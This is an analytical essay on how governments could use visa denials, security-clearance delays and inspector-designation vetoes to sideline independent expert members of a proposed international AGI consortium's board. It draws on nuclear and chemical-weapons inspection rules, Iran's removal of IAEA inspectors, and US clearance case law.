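# Security Clearances, Visas and Inspector Designation as State Leverage over Expert Board Members

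## Expert seats on an AGI consortium's board and the access they need

An AGI consortium is a project that several governments jointly fund and oversee to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do, at any level of expertise and for less money. Many people use a less demanding definition.

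No AGI consortium exists, and governments have so far only made declarations. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) reports that by early October 2026 the United States and 16 other countries had endorsed an initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI and widen researchers' access to advanced computing. This is far short of building a system together.

If governments set up a consortium, its board members would need to visit data centres in one or more countries and read documents, many of them secret. A government could stop a properly appointed member from doing the job by refusing a visa, a security clearance or a pass to the building. This would give states influence over who serves, beyond any say the charter gives them. Weapons inspectorates and international organisations have dealt with versions of this problem for decades.

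### Delegates and experts

An expert member holds a board seat because of technical or safety knowledge and does not take instructions from any government, whereas a state delegate represents a member government and votes as it directs.

The fullest case for expert members comes from a plan for a purely American project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) imagines that the US government has taken direct control of AGI development, and proposes that a civilian-led board of technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, should be able to stop it. The board would decide whether the project may train a model at a new scale and whether it may use a trained model for its own research. At each checkpoint, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe in a particular setting. At least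 one board member must be able to tell a good safety case from a bad one, which diplomats and generals usually can't do.

She also has a historical reason for wanting experts as full members. In 1945 the Interim Committee advised the US president on nuclear energy, including the use of the bomb against Japan. A panel of four physicists advised the committee, but they were not members and their recommendations were not binding. Officials had set up the panel partly to appease worried scientists, many of whom later disagreed with its conclusions. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a US agency whose members must by law be respected experts in nuclear safety. The Department of Energy must let that board into its nuclear facilities and respond to its recommendations, though it may reject them.

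Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that expertise in AI risk is much less settled than expertise in nuclear safety, and she warns against treating machine learning publications as a qualification. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts of catastrophic risk. She also worries about concentrated power, and would limit the board to technical safety as far as possible and leave strategy to others.

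The shortage of qualified people can make expert seats more vulnerable than state seats when a host country denies access. If the host turns away a state delegate, the delegate's government can send a colleague to keep its vote, and it can also retaliate. An expert member has no government to do this, and if only a few dozen people in the world can judge the evidence, a replacement may be hard to find.

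### The permissions an expert needs

Governments may first have to accept the expert. Weapons inspectorates use a procedure called designation, in which the international body names a person to work in a state and the state accepts or refuses that person. A consortium's charter could require the same for board members. The charter would then specify which governments decide, most likely the host state, where the consortium's offices or data centres are.

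The expert also needs a security clearance, which is a government's decision that it may trust a person with classified information up to a stated level. The expert's own government normally does the vetting, since it has the records, so even an expert who takes no instructions from that government depends on it for a clearance. But it can't give away another country's secrets, so the government that owns them has to decide whether the vetting is good enough.

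The host state controls entry to the country through its visa rules, though the expert's own government may also have some influence. Forethought lists threats that other countries could use to bring the United States into a joint project, including a ban on their citizens working on US-based AI projects. A government willing to ban its engineers from such work could also bar a single board member from serving.

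An expert with a visa still needs permission to enter the data centre. The host government may guard the site, or a company may run it; under MacAskill's plan, the project would contract development out to one or more companies. The designers of these projects mostly want the sites closed to remote access, so an expert could not inspect everything over a video link. Hastings-Woodhouse, for example, would air-gap the data centres that train the models, cutting them off from outside networks. Some evidence would then be available only to a person in the building.

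The last requirement is need to know, which means that a cleared person's duties must call for the particular information requested. The owner of the secret decides this, either the government that classified the document or, for trade secrets, the company that wrote it. An expert needs this permission again for every new document.

### Refusing the appointment and refusing access

A charter can give a government an appointment veto, which is the right to reject a candidate, and everyone can see who has it. The US Senate has a veto over appointments to the nuclear safety board that Hastings-Woodhouse takes as her model, because it must confirm the president's nominees. A charter can also limit the veto, for instance by setting a deadline after which silence counts as consent.

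An access veto is the power to keep a person from serving, in law or in effect, by refusing clearance, entry or site access. Charters usually don't mention this power, which comes from national secrecy and immigration laws that governments wrote for other purposes. A government can vote for a candidate's appointment and still keep them from serving by leaving their visa application unprocessed.

The effect depends on which permission the expert lacks. An expert who cannot enter the country, or who has no clearance at all, may be unable to take the seat, and their absence can change the result of a vote. Suppose a board of nine can approve a training run only with two thirds of the votes cast. If five members favour the run and four oppose it, it falls one vote short of the six it needs. If a government keeps two of the opponents out, five votes out of seven are enough and the run goes ahead.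 If the charter instead required two thirds of all nine seats, the run would still need six votes, and keeping opponents away would not help it pass. Hastings-Woodhouse asks for a supermajority at each checkpoint but does not specify the fraction or what it is a fraction of.

An expert who has a seat but cannot read the evidence can still vote, but she has to rely on somebody else's summary. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed rule, the project must stop unless it makes a positive case for safety, so a member who has not seen that case has a good reason to vote no. But her colleagues can outvote her, and to outsiders it will look as if an independent expert took part in the decision.

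Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests new models from American companies, often before release, faced a similar problem in 2026. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, reports that the Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models until US authorities had judged them secure. Anthropic did not give the institute the latest version of its Mythos model and did not explain why. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, instead describes the American decision as a request, and dates the news of its reversal to 11 October. Asked whether the new arrangement would last, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Bloomberg that "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

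None of these reports describes the United States rejecting a British evaluator by name. The evaluators kept their jobs but lost access to the models they were supposed to evaluate. The parallel with a consortium is only partial, because the models belonged to private companies and the institute is a national agency with no board seat. But the case does show that the United States was willing to cut off a close ally's evaluators. The same Bloomberg story mentions that the US government had earlier in the year blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. If a similar nationality rule applied to a consortium, it would deny a foreign expert member access to the models however well her own government had vetted her.

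### What the published proposals provide

MacAskill's plan, "Intelsat for AGI", is the most detailed design for a consortium and includes a draft treaty in plain English. It is named after the international organisation that set up the first global communications satellite network. The consortium has nine founding members: the five countries in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four that matter to the supply of advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The United States gets 52% of the votes and half the computing power. The board of governors consists of representatives of countries with more than 1% of the investment, so every seat belongs to a state delegate.

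The draft treaty mentions experts only once, providing that an expert committee will decide, if necessary, whether the project has reached AGI. The members must replace this interim treaty with a definitive one within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. The committee's finding could therefore start the five-year period, and the experts would presumably want to examine the system before making it. Neither the body of the note nor the draft treaty has any rule on clearing, vetting or admitting them, or anyone else.

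Forethought's note proposes the Five Eyes countries as founders partly because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. Those arrangements cover five of the nine founders, and the note offers no equivalent for the other four. The plan also splits the encrypted model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) among the founding members, and gives each founder's leadership access to kill switches in the data centres. Both measures protect governments against an American takeover of the project, but neither entitles anyone to enter and inspect its facilities.

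If a dispute over a person's access did reach MacAskill's board, the United States would probably win it. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, need two thirds of the votes. Everything else needs a simple majority, which the United States has by itself. The draft treaty's list of major decisions includes shutting out a would-be member of the organisation, but not shutting out an individual. This follows from the plan's general bargain, described in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which introduces MacAskill's research note and the others in the series. Under that bargain, other countries get real influence over a small number of decisions and the United States runs the project day to day. The introduction also describes most of the series as closer to work in progress than to finished research, and Forethought does not currently plan to take it further.

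*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, an earlier proposal by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), pays more attention to vetting. It proposes a single institution with a monopoly on advanced AI, housed in a highly secure facility on neutral ground. Its scientists would undergo strict background checks and lifestyle monitoring, work in separate compartments, and face prison for leaking. Selection would depend on expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and international representation. The main text does not describe a board, and it does not specify which government would run the checks or what would happen if two governments disagreed about a candidate. A neutral location would help with some of these problems, but the host country would still control entry. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that security may narrow participation, and they expect some countries to join without access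 to the research.

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) wrote *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* for "AI bridge powers", countries with plenty of AI talent and some computing power that are too small to keep up with the United States and China alone. They want a few core facilities, fewer than the number of member states. Some members would therefore have none at home, and their experts would always be working under another government's entry rules. They recommend oversight by member states and operational autonomy for the appointed leadership. The blueprint does not specify who would sit on a board, and it has no rules on clearance, vetting or entry. The closest it comes is a remark that different levels of participation should take national security risks into account.

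Hastings-Woodhouse is the only one of these authors to specify an access right for board members, who would get the same access to data centres, information and personnel as on-site contractors. She mentions clearances only for a separate treaty verification team, which could sit outside the core project and so need less stringent ones. That may be enough for her purposes, because a single government would appoint the board, clear it and own the sites. In a consortium's charter, the same clause would leave the harder problem of clearance unsolved. Contractors inside a secret facility would presumably hold the host's clearance, and a foreign expert with a right to equal access would still have to get one.

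Two other proposals show how heavily access depends on who the members are. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) takes Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens under high containment, as a precedent for running a shared AI laboratory, and considers how to prevent unauthorised access. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two main rivals back one laboratory together. Such a project would have no Five Eyes arrangement to rely on, and each government would have to decide whether to admit people the other had vetted.

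### One expert, three governments

Suppose an engineer from state A wins an expert seat. The consortium has its offices and one data centre in state B, and a second data centre in state C. The charter lets each host state reject individuals by name. The board's first vote is on whether to begin a large training run, and the safety case relies on tests from both data centres and on classified papers from B and C. To cast an informed vote, she needs the following:

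| Permission | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of the name | | Accepts her | Accepts her |
| Clearance | Vets and clears her | Recognises A's clearance | Recognises A's clearance |
| Entry | | Issues a visa | Issues a visa |
| Site | | Admits her to the data centre | Admits her to the data centre |
| Need to know | | Releases its papers | Releases its papers |

That makes eleven decisions, even if each state's papers count as one. If each decision had a 95% chance of being favourable and all were independent, she would have only about a 57% chance of getting all eleven approvals. The 95% is invented, and the decisions are certainly not independent, since a government that is content with her will probably agree at every step and one that objects needs to refuse only once. It is probably better to count three governments than eleven permits, which gives her about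 an 86% chance at the same odds. The number of permits does affect delay, though, because B and C can't recognise a clearance that A has not yet granted, and neither is likely to release secret papers before recognising it.

The arrangement also unintentionally favours experts from the countries that host the data centres. A citizen of B would need only nine decisions from two governments, because she needs no visa for B and B itself does the vetting.

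If C delays the engineer's visa but everything else goes smoothly, she can still attend the meeting in B, read B's papers and vote. But if C's data centre is air-gapped, she cannot check the tests there and has to rely on a colleague's account of them. The minutes record a full board, and C has not formally objected to anyone.

Experts can arrange access more easily for a scheduled vote than for an emergency. Under the emergency procedure that Hastings-Woodhouse sets out, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run. A credible concern would reach the board within hours, and the board would make the final decision on whether to resume. An expert who had to apply for a visa or site pass for each visit would miss that decision.

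## A state's right to refuse named inspectors

Governments could refuse individual nuclear inspectors long before anyone proposed an AGI consortium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors normally need designation for each country where they work, and a government can later reject an inspector it has accepted. This right to refuse comes from the safeguards agreements, the treaties under which countries let the inspectors in. Some other inspection treaties give governments less room to refuse.

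### Designation at the IAEA

The IAEA set out the basic procedure in *The Agency's Inspectors* (1960), a memorandum from its Board of Governors, the group of member states that supervises the Agency. Under the memorandum's annex, the Director General, who heads the Agency, writes to the government with the proposed inspector's name, nationality and grade, and certifies his qualifications. The government has 30 days to reply. If it accepts, the Director General may designate the inspector for that country. If it objects, then or at any later time, the Director General must propose someone else. He may take the matter to the Board only if the government keeps refusing and he thinks the refusals would impede inspections.

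A footnote defines "designation" as assigning an inspector to a task, not hiring one. An inspector refused by one government therefore keeps his job, and the Agency can send him to another country. A refusal does fairly little harm to anyone, at least while inspectors are interchangeable. It would do more harm to a consortium's board, because a member who can't enter the host state has nowhere else to do the job.

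In 1960 the Board also considered who the inspectors should be. One proposal would have allowed only regular Agency officials to serve. Another would have based selection on broad representation of the member states. It would also have let the country under inspection, and any country that had supplied the Agency with nuclear material or special equipment, ask to put inspectors of its own choosing on a team. The Board postponed the decision for a year. The IAEA's *The Agency's Inspectorate* (1961) records the Board's decision that the Director General would appoint the inspectors as Agency staff, once the Board had approved the candidates he recommended. The governments on the Board therefore have a say on each candidate before the country under inspection does.

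The Board brought the 1960 procedure into effect at the same time, but only as a guide for negotiators. The procedure binds a country only if that country's agreement with the Agency includes it.

The IAEA's later model agreement for parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), INFCIRC/153, keeps nearly all of this. The Agency "shall secure the consent of the State" to each designation. The government again has 30 days to reply and can refuse without giving a reason. The Director General may designate only people the government has accepted. A government that never replies misses its deadline but still keeps the inspector out, because the model agreement does not treat silence as consent.

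The one exception applies at the start of a new agreement, when the Agency needs inspectors to check the country's first declaration of its nuclear material. The two sides should then complete the designations within 30 days if possible. If they can't, the Agency gets temporary inspectors for this work. The drafters evidently saw that slow replies could delay the whole system, but they did not extend the exception to routine inspections.

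Nothing in the model agreement stops a government from objecting to an inspector as late as the day before he arrives. The Agency must normally give a week's notice of a routine inspection, or 24 hours for plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5%, and the notice must name the inspectors. The Agency may carry out some routine inspections unannounced, which limits late objections a little.

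A government can delay an inspector's designation without breaking any rule. Suppose the Agency needs one more specialist for a country, and the government takes the full 30 days to turn down each of four candidates. The post stays empty for four months, plus the time the Agency takes to find each new candidate. Whether four refusals count as "repeated" is a matter of judgement, since INFCIRC/153 does not define the word. It also does not specify what the Board should do about a referral, beyond "appropriate action".

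The Board has stronger powers elsewhere in the model agreement. If it decides that a step by the country is essential and urgent for verification, it can call on the country to act without delay. If it finds that the Agency can't verify that nuclear material has stayed out of weapons, it can report the country, ultimately to the UN Security Council, but it must first give the country every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. These powers are much better suited to a breakdown of inspections than to a dispute over one inspector.

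Either side can also take most disputes about the agreement to binding arbitration by a tribunal of three. Each side picks one arbitrator, and those two elect the third. If a seat is still empty after 30 days, either side can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to fill it, so forming the tribunal alone could take more than two months. The Agency might well lose, because the government has an express right to object.

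### Rules that make refusal harder

After the 1991 Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq had hidden much of a nuclear weapons programme from inspectors. The Agency responded with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary treaty that gives inspectors access to more places and information. The protocol also changes what happens when a government does not reply to the notice naming an inspector: if it does not reject the inspector within three months, the inspector is considered designated.

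The U.S. State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002) explains that when the Board approves a new inspector, the Director General notifies the United States, which has three months to reject him. If it does not, he counts as designated, a rule called deemed acceptance. The United States must then issue a multiple-entry visa, valid for at least a year, within a month of a request. If the United States never replied to the notification, an inspector would therefore wait about four months at most, provided the Agency applied for the visa promptly, whereas under INFCIRC/153 he could wait indefinitely.

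The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' inventory entry *Additional Protocol* (2021) slightly overstates the commitment when it describes countries with a protocol as agreeing to accept inspector designations. The United States can still reject anyone within the three months, and the State Department notes that the country also keeps its right to withdraw acceptance later. Deemed acceptance solves the problem of a slow or inattentive government but does very little about one that wants to keep somebody out.

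The protocol also does not apply everywhere. The James Martin Center counts 143 protocols in force, but the Russian and Chinese versions give inspectors no physical access to any facility, so it matters little which inspectors those two countries accept under them. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Syria, all with significant nuclear activities, have not begun to negotiate one. Iran signed in December 2003, but its protocol was still not in force in October 2024.

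Chemical weapons inspectors work under tighter rules, set out in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The convention's Technical Secretariat sends every member government a list of proposed inspectors with their nationalities, ranks and qualifications. Everyone on the list counts as designated unless the government rejects them in writing within 30 days of acknowledging receipt. It need not give a reason. The government must also issue visas by the same deadline, valid for at least two years. It has to acknowledge the list "immediately", but the 30 days start only when it does, so an uncooperative government could stall by delaying its acknowledgement.

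The annex is also stricter about later objections. A government may object at any time to an inspector it has accepted, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the government has notice of an inspection, it may not try to remove anyone named in the inspection team. If a government objects to an inspector on 1 June, and on 20 June the Secretariat announces an inspection for that week with her in the team, she can take part because the objection does not take effect until 1 July. Under an INFCIRC/153 agreement, the government could have kept her out.

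Governments must also accept enough inspectors for the Secretariat to rotate them. This protects the inspectorate as a whole, but not individual inspectors. If the Secretariat needs 15 inspectors for a country and the government accepts 15, the government can refuse a sixteenth indefinitely, even if she is the best of them. The Director-General can refer refusals to the Executive Council, a committee of member states, if they leave too few inspectors or otherwise hamper the Secretariat's work. Unlike the head of the IAEA, he does not have to wait for repeated refusals.

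The annex also covers facilities that one country has on another's territory. Inspectors at these facilities must go through designation with both governments, and either can reject them. The engineer in the consortium example would be in much the same position, because she needs both host states to accept her.

Euratom, the European nuclear community, gives governments no right to refuse inspectors. Under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), the European Commission recruits the inspectors. Article 81 requires it to consult a government before an inspector's first assignment in its country, and that consultation covers all the inspector's later assignments there. If anyone opposes an inspection, the Commission asks the President of the Court of Justice of the European Union to order it, and the President must decide within three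 days. When delay would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the President's approval afterwards. The national authorities must then make sure the inspectors get in.

Strictly, this procedure covers opposition to an inspection, not objections to a particular inspector. But a government that turned an inspector away at the gate because it objected to him would presumably be opposing the inspection.

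| Rules | Who proposes | Deadline for the government | Grounds required | Effect of silence | Recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INFCIRC/153 | Director General | 30 days | None | Inspector stays out | Another candidate; the Board, if repeated refusals impede inspections |
| Additional Protocol (US version) | Director General, after Board approval | Three months | None mentioned | Inspector counts as designated | That of the underlying safeguards agreement, where compatible |
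| Chemical Weapons Convention | Technical Secretariat | 30 days from acknowledging the list | None; a reason is optional | Inspector counts as designated | Further candidates; the Executive Council |
| Euratom, Article 81 | European Commission | None given; one consultation before the first assignment | No right to refuse | None specified | Court order within three days if anyone opposes an inspection |

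Even the governments with the least say over who inspects them have kept some control over where inspectors go. Euratom's safeguards do not cover nuclear material that is being specially processed for defence, or that a military establishment holds afterwards. The American protocol lets the United States exclude any activity with direct national security significance, and the United States alone decides what qualifies. The United States can also restrict inspectors it has accepted. The State Department lists measures such as covering equipment and, in exceptional cases, letting only individual inspectors into certain parts of a site, so an inspector with a designation and a visa can still be kept out of an area that a colleague may enter.

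### Iran's removal of experienced inspectors

The best-documented use of the right to object came on 16 September 2023, when Iran told the IAEA that it was withdrawing its acceptance of several inspectors, a step called de-designation. Iran had recently de-designated one other inspector. In the *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (2023), Rafael Grossi put the combined loss at about a third of the core group of the Agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran. They had done essential work at the country's enrichment plants and had, he said, "unique knowledge in enrichment technology". Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and at high levels it produces material for bombs. An inspector without this background might not recognise a problem at such a plant.

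Grossi conceded that the removals were "formally permitted" under Iran's agreement but objected to how Iran had used the right. He called the removals disproportionate and unprecedented, and said they directly and severely affected the Agency's ability to inspect. He asked the Iranian government to reconsider.

Iran's foreign ministry described the move as retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to AFP's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). Its explanation had nothing to do with the inspectors' conduct. The four governments had issued a joint statement that week accusing Iran of refusing to engage with the Agency, and were threatening a new resolution against Iran. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2023) adds that they had called on Iran to cooperate immediately on several issues, including uranium traces that inspectors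 had found at undeclared sites. The ministry's spokesman, Nasser Kanani, accused the four of abusing the Board for their own purposes, but said that Iran would continue to cooperate within its existing agreements.

It can be argued that Iran exceeded its rights. The paragraph of INFCIRC/153 that lets a country object to inspectors first requires it to take the steps they need to work effectively, and another paragraph requires the country and the Agency to cooperate. On this reading, a government may object to individual inspectors as long as it doesn't cripple the inspections. But the paragraph on objections already covers repeated refusals that impede inspections, and it provides for the Director General to refer them to the Board. If any harmful refusal broke the agreement, he would not have to wait for repeated ones. Grossi seems to have accepted this, since he appealed to the cooperation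 that "should exist" and did not claim a breach.

It is unclear whether the referral rule covered the case, because Iran had removed inspectors it had earlier accepted, most of them on one day, rather than rejecting a series of replacements. Grossi did not announce a referral in his statement.

The Additional Protocol would not have helped much had it been in force, because a government with a protocol can still withdraw its acceptance of inspectors. Under the chemical weapons rules, the Agency would have kept its inspectors for another 30 days, and Grossi could have argued that Iran no longer accepted enough of them. But they would still all have been gone by mid-October.

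In June 2024 the Board passed a resolution that included a call for Iran to reverse the removals. That November, Iran International, a Persian-language news channel based in London, reported that Iran had agreed to consider accepting four additional experienced inspectors, which did not commit it to accepting any. At the same time Iran was preparing to cap its stock of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade, at around 185 kg. The two steps look like parts of one offer, made shortly before a Board meeting. If so, Iran had found a second use for its right to refuse inspectors, because it could now offer to reverse some of the removals.

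After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran also restricted access to the sites. This affected even inspectors to whom Iran had no objection, so a different designation rule would not have prevented it.

The removals of 2023 were unprecedented in scale, but Iran had objected to inspectors before. World Nuclear News' *IAEA appoints new head of inspections* reports that in 2010 Grossi's predecessor, Yukiya Amano, told the Board of his "great regret" that Iran had objected to two inspectors who had recently worked there. In both years Iran rejected inspectors it had already seen at work. De-designation is more worrying than an initial refusal because the government knows more about the inspector. At first it has only a name, a nationality and qualifications, but after a few visits it also knows what questions he asks. A government could use the right to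 remove the most persistent inspectors, and the rest would presumably notice. Such a motive is hard to prove in any particular case because a government does not have to give a reason.

Iran has also used detention to put pressure on an IAEA inspector. In 2019 the U.S. government's *IAEA Board of Governors* statement condemned the detention as "an outrageous provocation". The chemical weapons annex gives inspectors the same personal inviolability as diplomats from their arrival in a country until they leave. INFCIRC/153 leaves such protections mostly to a separate agreement on the Agency's privileges and immunities. Experts who fear detention may decide not to go, so the government would not need to refuse them.

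### Refusal by nationality

According to Dawn, an unnamed diplomat in Vienna told reporters in 2023 that Iran had removed all the French and German members of the inspection team, and that the team had no American or British members to begin with. If so, the team no longer had anyone from the four countries Iran was complaining about. The account comes from one diplomat, and Grossi's statement does not mention nationalities, but the diplomat's account fits Iran's own explanation well.

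Excluding inspectors by nationality can also remove a lot of expertise. The United States, Britain, France and Germany all have enrichment plants, so their citizens are more likely than most to have worked in one. A consortium would face the same problem, because experience with the most advanced AI systems is concentrated in a few countries. A host state that barred the citizens of two or three of them could rule out many of the best candidates without questioning anyone's competence.

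Iraq may have been selective about nationality much earlier. After Israel bombed Iraq's Tammuz reactor near Baghdad in June 1981, Roger Richter, an American who had just resigned as an IAEA inspector, told the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the inspections could not have been relied on to catch Iraq cheating. According to JTA's *Nuclear Expert Says International Inspection Agency Could Not Have Detected an Iraqi Plutonium Switch*, he said that Iraq had admitted only Soviet and Hungarian inspectors since 1976. Iraq had approved a Frenchman in January 1981, but he had not yet carried out an inspection.

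This is weaker evidence than it first appears. The abstract of *Testimony from a former safeguards inspector*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports only that Soviet and Hungarian nationals conducted all the inspections. That could be because Iraq rejected everyone else, or because the Agency had stopped proposing people it expected Iraq to reject. It could also be partly chance, if only a few inspectors ever went. Both accounts also come from Richter, who had been responsible for a region that included Iraq, but Time's *Could Iraq Have Cheated* notes that he had never personally inspected the reactor.

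Sigvard Eklund, then the IAEA's Director General, rejected Richter's larger claim, saying that the agency's inspectors or the French technicians at the site would very probably have detected any secret activity. They disagreed about whether Iraq could have cheated, which depends on more than the inspectors' nationality. But nationality also affects whether other countries believe the result. The Soviet Union was a major arms supplier to Iraq and Hungary was a Soviet ally, so a clean report from their citizens was unlikely to reassure Israel, however careful the inspectors had been.

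Governments have reason to worry about foreign inspectors. INFCIRC/153 forbids the Agency to pass confidential information to any country, but the country under inspection can't check what inspectors tell their own governments after they go home. Refusing citizens of a hostile country is a crude protection, but it has almost no downside for the government. Being able to refuse them may also make governments more willing to accept inspections.

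The case against refusing inspectors to punish their governments rests on the Board's 1961 decision, under which inspectors are Agency staff. A French inspector does not represent France, and a government that removes him to punish France is treating him as a French delegate. Such a removal would be easier to defend if the Board had adopted the other proposal and let some governments choose inspectors for a team. An expert member of a consortium's board would be in the same position as the French inspector. The host state could hold her government's behaviour against her, although she takes no instructions from that government and could not change what it does.

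INFCIRC/153 gives the Agency little basis for objecting, since its test is whether repeated refusals impede inspections, regardless of whether they are fair. A government that refuses every American but accepts plenty of other qualified inspectors can argue that inspections are going ahead as planned, and can probably keep refusing Americans for decades.

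## Security clearances and the limits of court review

When a government rejects a nuclear inspector, the inspector keeps his job, and the head of his agency can refer repeated refusals to its Board. But a person who loses a US security clearance usually loses their job, and American courts hardly ever examine whether the government had a good reason. An AGI consortium would probably depend on American secrets more than on any other country's, so American clearance rules could determine much of what its expert members can read.

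### How a US clearance works

The rules on access to classified information come mostly from presidential orders. Officials classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much harm its disclosure could do. To see it, an employee must have a clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know the particular information, as the federal appeals judge Katsas (2024) explains in *Jason Lee v. Merrick Garland*.

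People can't apply for a clearance themselves. An agency, or a company working for one, has to want them for a post that requires it. The government then investigates their background, more thoroughly if the post would let them do more damage. The head of the agency, or an official they authorize, decides whether to grant the clearance.

In general, only US citizens can get a clearance. An applicant's history must show loyalty, sound judgement and freedom from "conflicting allegiances", among other things, and officials must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. They can therefore refuse a clearance without finding anything wrong with the applicant. The Supreme Court has given the example of an applicant whose close relatives live in a hostile country. In *Ryan v. Reno* (1999), the Justice Department had turned down applicants because they had lived outside the United States for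 a long time.

A foreign expert would therefore need the United States to recognise her own government's clearance. American experts might also have trouble getting cleared, since many AI researchers have studied or worked abroad or have family there. An official could even see a duty to the consortium as a conflicting allegiance, though no case has addressed this.

Agencies keep checking people after granting them clearances. The FBI, for instance, periodically gives its staff polygraph tests. If an agency has doubts about someone, it can suspend the clearance before investigating. Before a final refusal or revocation, the person is normally given the reasons and a chance to reply, and can appeal within the government.

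If a company officer loses his clearance, the company may also lose its eligibility for secret work, according to National Law Review's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Employment Claims in the Space and Defense Sectors*. The company then has a strong reason to replace him, even if it disagrees with the decision.

### Delay without a refusal

An agency can keep someone out by not deciding on their clearance, because a clearance requires a positive decision. A state's silence has the same effect on inspectors under INFCIRC/153. The Additional Protocol's rule that silence counts as acceptance would be hard to copy for clearances, because officials are supposed to clear only people they are confident about.

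Thomas Egan, whose case later reached the Supreme Court, started work at a US Navy submarine base on 29 November 1981. On 16 February 1983, nearly 15 months later, the Navy told him that it intended to refuse him a clearance. In the meantime it had promoted him but given him only limited duties and had not let him board a submarine. An expert board member who waited that long would spend about two fifths of a three-year term without access to classified papers, even if she was eventually cleared.

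An applicant who is still waiting for a clearance can be worse off than one who has been refused. When the Navy refused Egan a clearance, it had to give him its reasons and let him see the evidence and appeal. An applicant who has heard nothing has no decision to appeal. An agency that wants to keep someone out but has a weak case therefore has a reason to leave the application pending.

American courts have given little help to people who say their clearances were withheld unfairly. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against a man who had applied for a job at the Department of Homeland Security and said that officials had held up his clearance because he had earlier complained of disability discrimination. According to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026), the court upheld the dismissal of his claim because judging it would have meant scrutinising clearance decisions.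 Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) adds that the court described this bar on review as a "nonjurisdictional limit". That usually means that the government has to raise the limit itself or risk losing it, but it is unlikely to forget.

An agency can also stop processing an application without formally refusing it. The CIA did this to Nathan Mowery after a psychological evaluation, and he sued for religious discrimination. The CIA said it had not denied him a clearance. According to National Law Review, in 2022 the Fourth Circuit still treated the evaluation as a security judgement that courts may not review, because it dealt with his reliability and his ability to protect secrets. Mowery therefore could not get a ruling on his complaint.

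### Department of the Navy v. Egan

Egan worked at a base in Bremerton, Washington, that repairs and resupplies nuclear-armed Trident submarines. The Navy treated every job there as sensitive, including his as a labourer. It refused him a clearance because of convictions for assault and for possessing a gun as a felon, two older gun convictions he had left off his application, and his own account of past drinking problems. Egan replied that he had paid his debt to society, that he had not understood the form to ask about convictions more than seven years old, and that he had not had a problem with alcohol for three years.

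The Navy was not persuaded, and it had no nonsensitive job to offer him. It dismissed him in July 1983, before its internal appeals board had considered the clearance refusal, which the board later upheld.

Egan appealed his dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees. The parties agreed that the Board could review the dismissal but disagreed about whether it could also examine the Navy's reasons for refusing the clearance. A Board official ruled that it could, and found for Egan because the Navy had not submitted the criteria it used. The full Board reversed her decision, but the Federal Circuit then reversed the Board, holding that it could review the Navy's reasons.

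In 1988 the Supreme Court decided *Department of the Navy v. Egan* for the Navy by five votes to three. Writing for the majority, Blackmun (1988) called the question a "narrow" one about the Board's powers under a statute. Congress had given the Board power to check only whether the Navy had refused the clearance, whether it had followed the required procedure for the dismissal, and whether it could have moved Egan to a nonsensitive job.

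Blackmun also argued more broadly that nobody has a "right" to a clearance, and that the decision is a prediction about whether a person might give away secrets, perhaps under pressure. He wrote that people with experience in protecting secrets have to make that prediction, and that an outside body can't reasonably decide how much risk is acceptable. He added that the president's authority over secrets comes mainly from the Constitution and does not depend on a grant from Congress.

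He also argued that the Board's standard of proof did not suit clearance decisions. An agency may grant a clearance only if doing so is "clearly consistent" with national security, but it had to justify a dismissal to the Board by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that its case was more likely right than wrong. If officials put the chance that a man would leak secrets at one in five, a board that asked only what was more likely than not might restore his clearance, even though few people would call giving him access to nuclear submarines clearly consistent with national security.

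Justice White, who dissented with Brennan and Marshall, thought the majority had rewritten the law. Congress had created a separate procedure for dismissals on security grounds, which gave the employee a hearing within the agency. The Navy had instead dismissed Egan under the ordinary procedure, which provided a hearing before the Board. Under the majority's ruling, neither the Navy nor the Board gave Egan a hearing on the reasons for denying his clearance. Blackmun replied that the security procedure was harsher overall, because it would have allowed the Navy to suspend Egan without pay and given him no review outside the agency.

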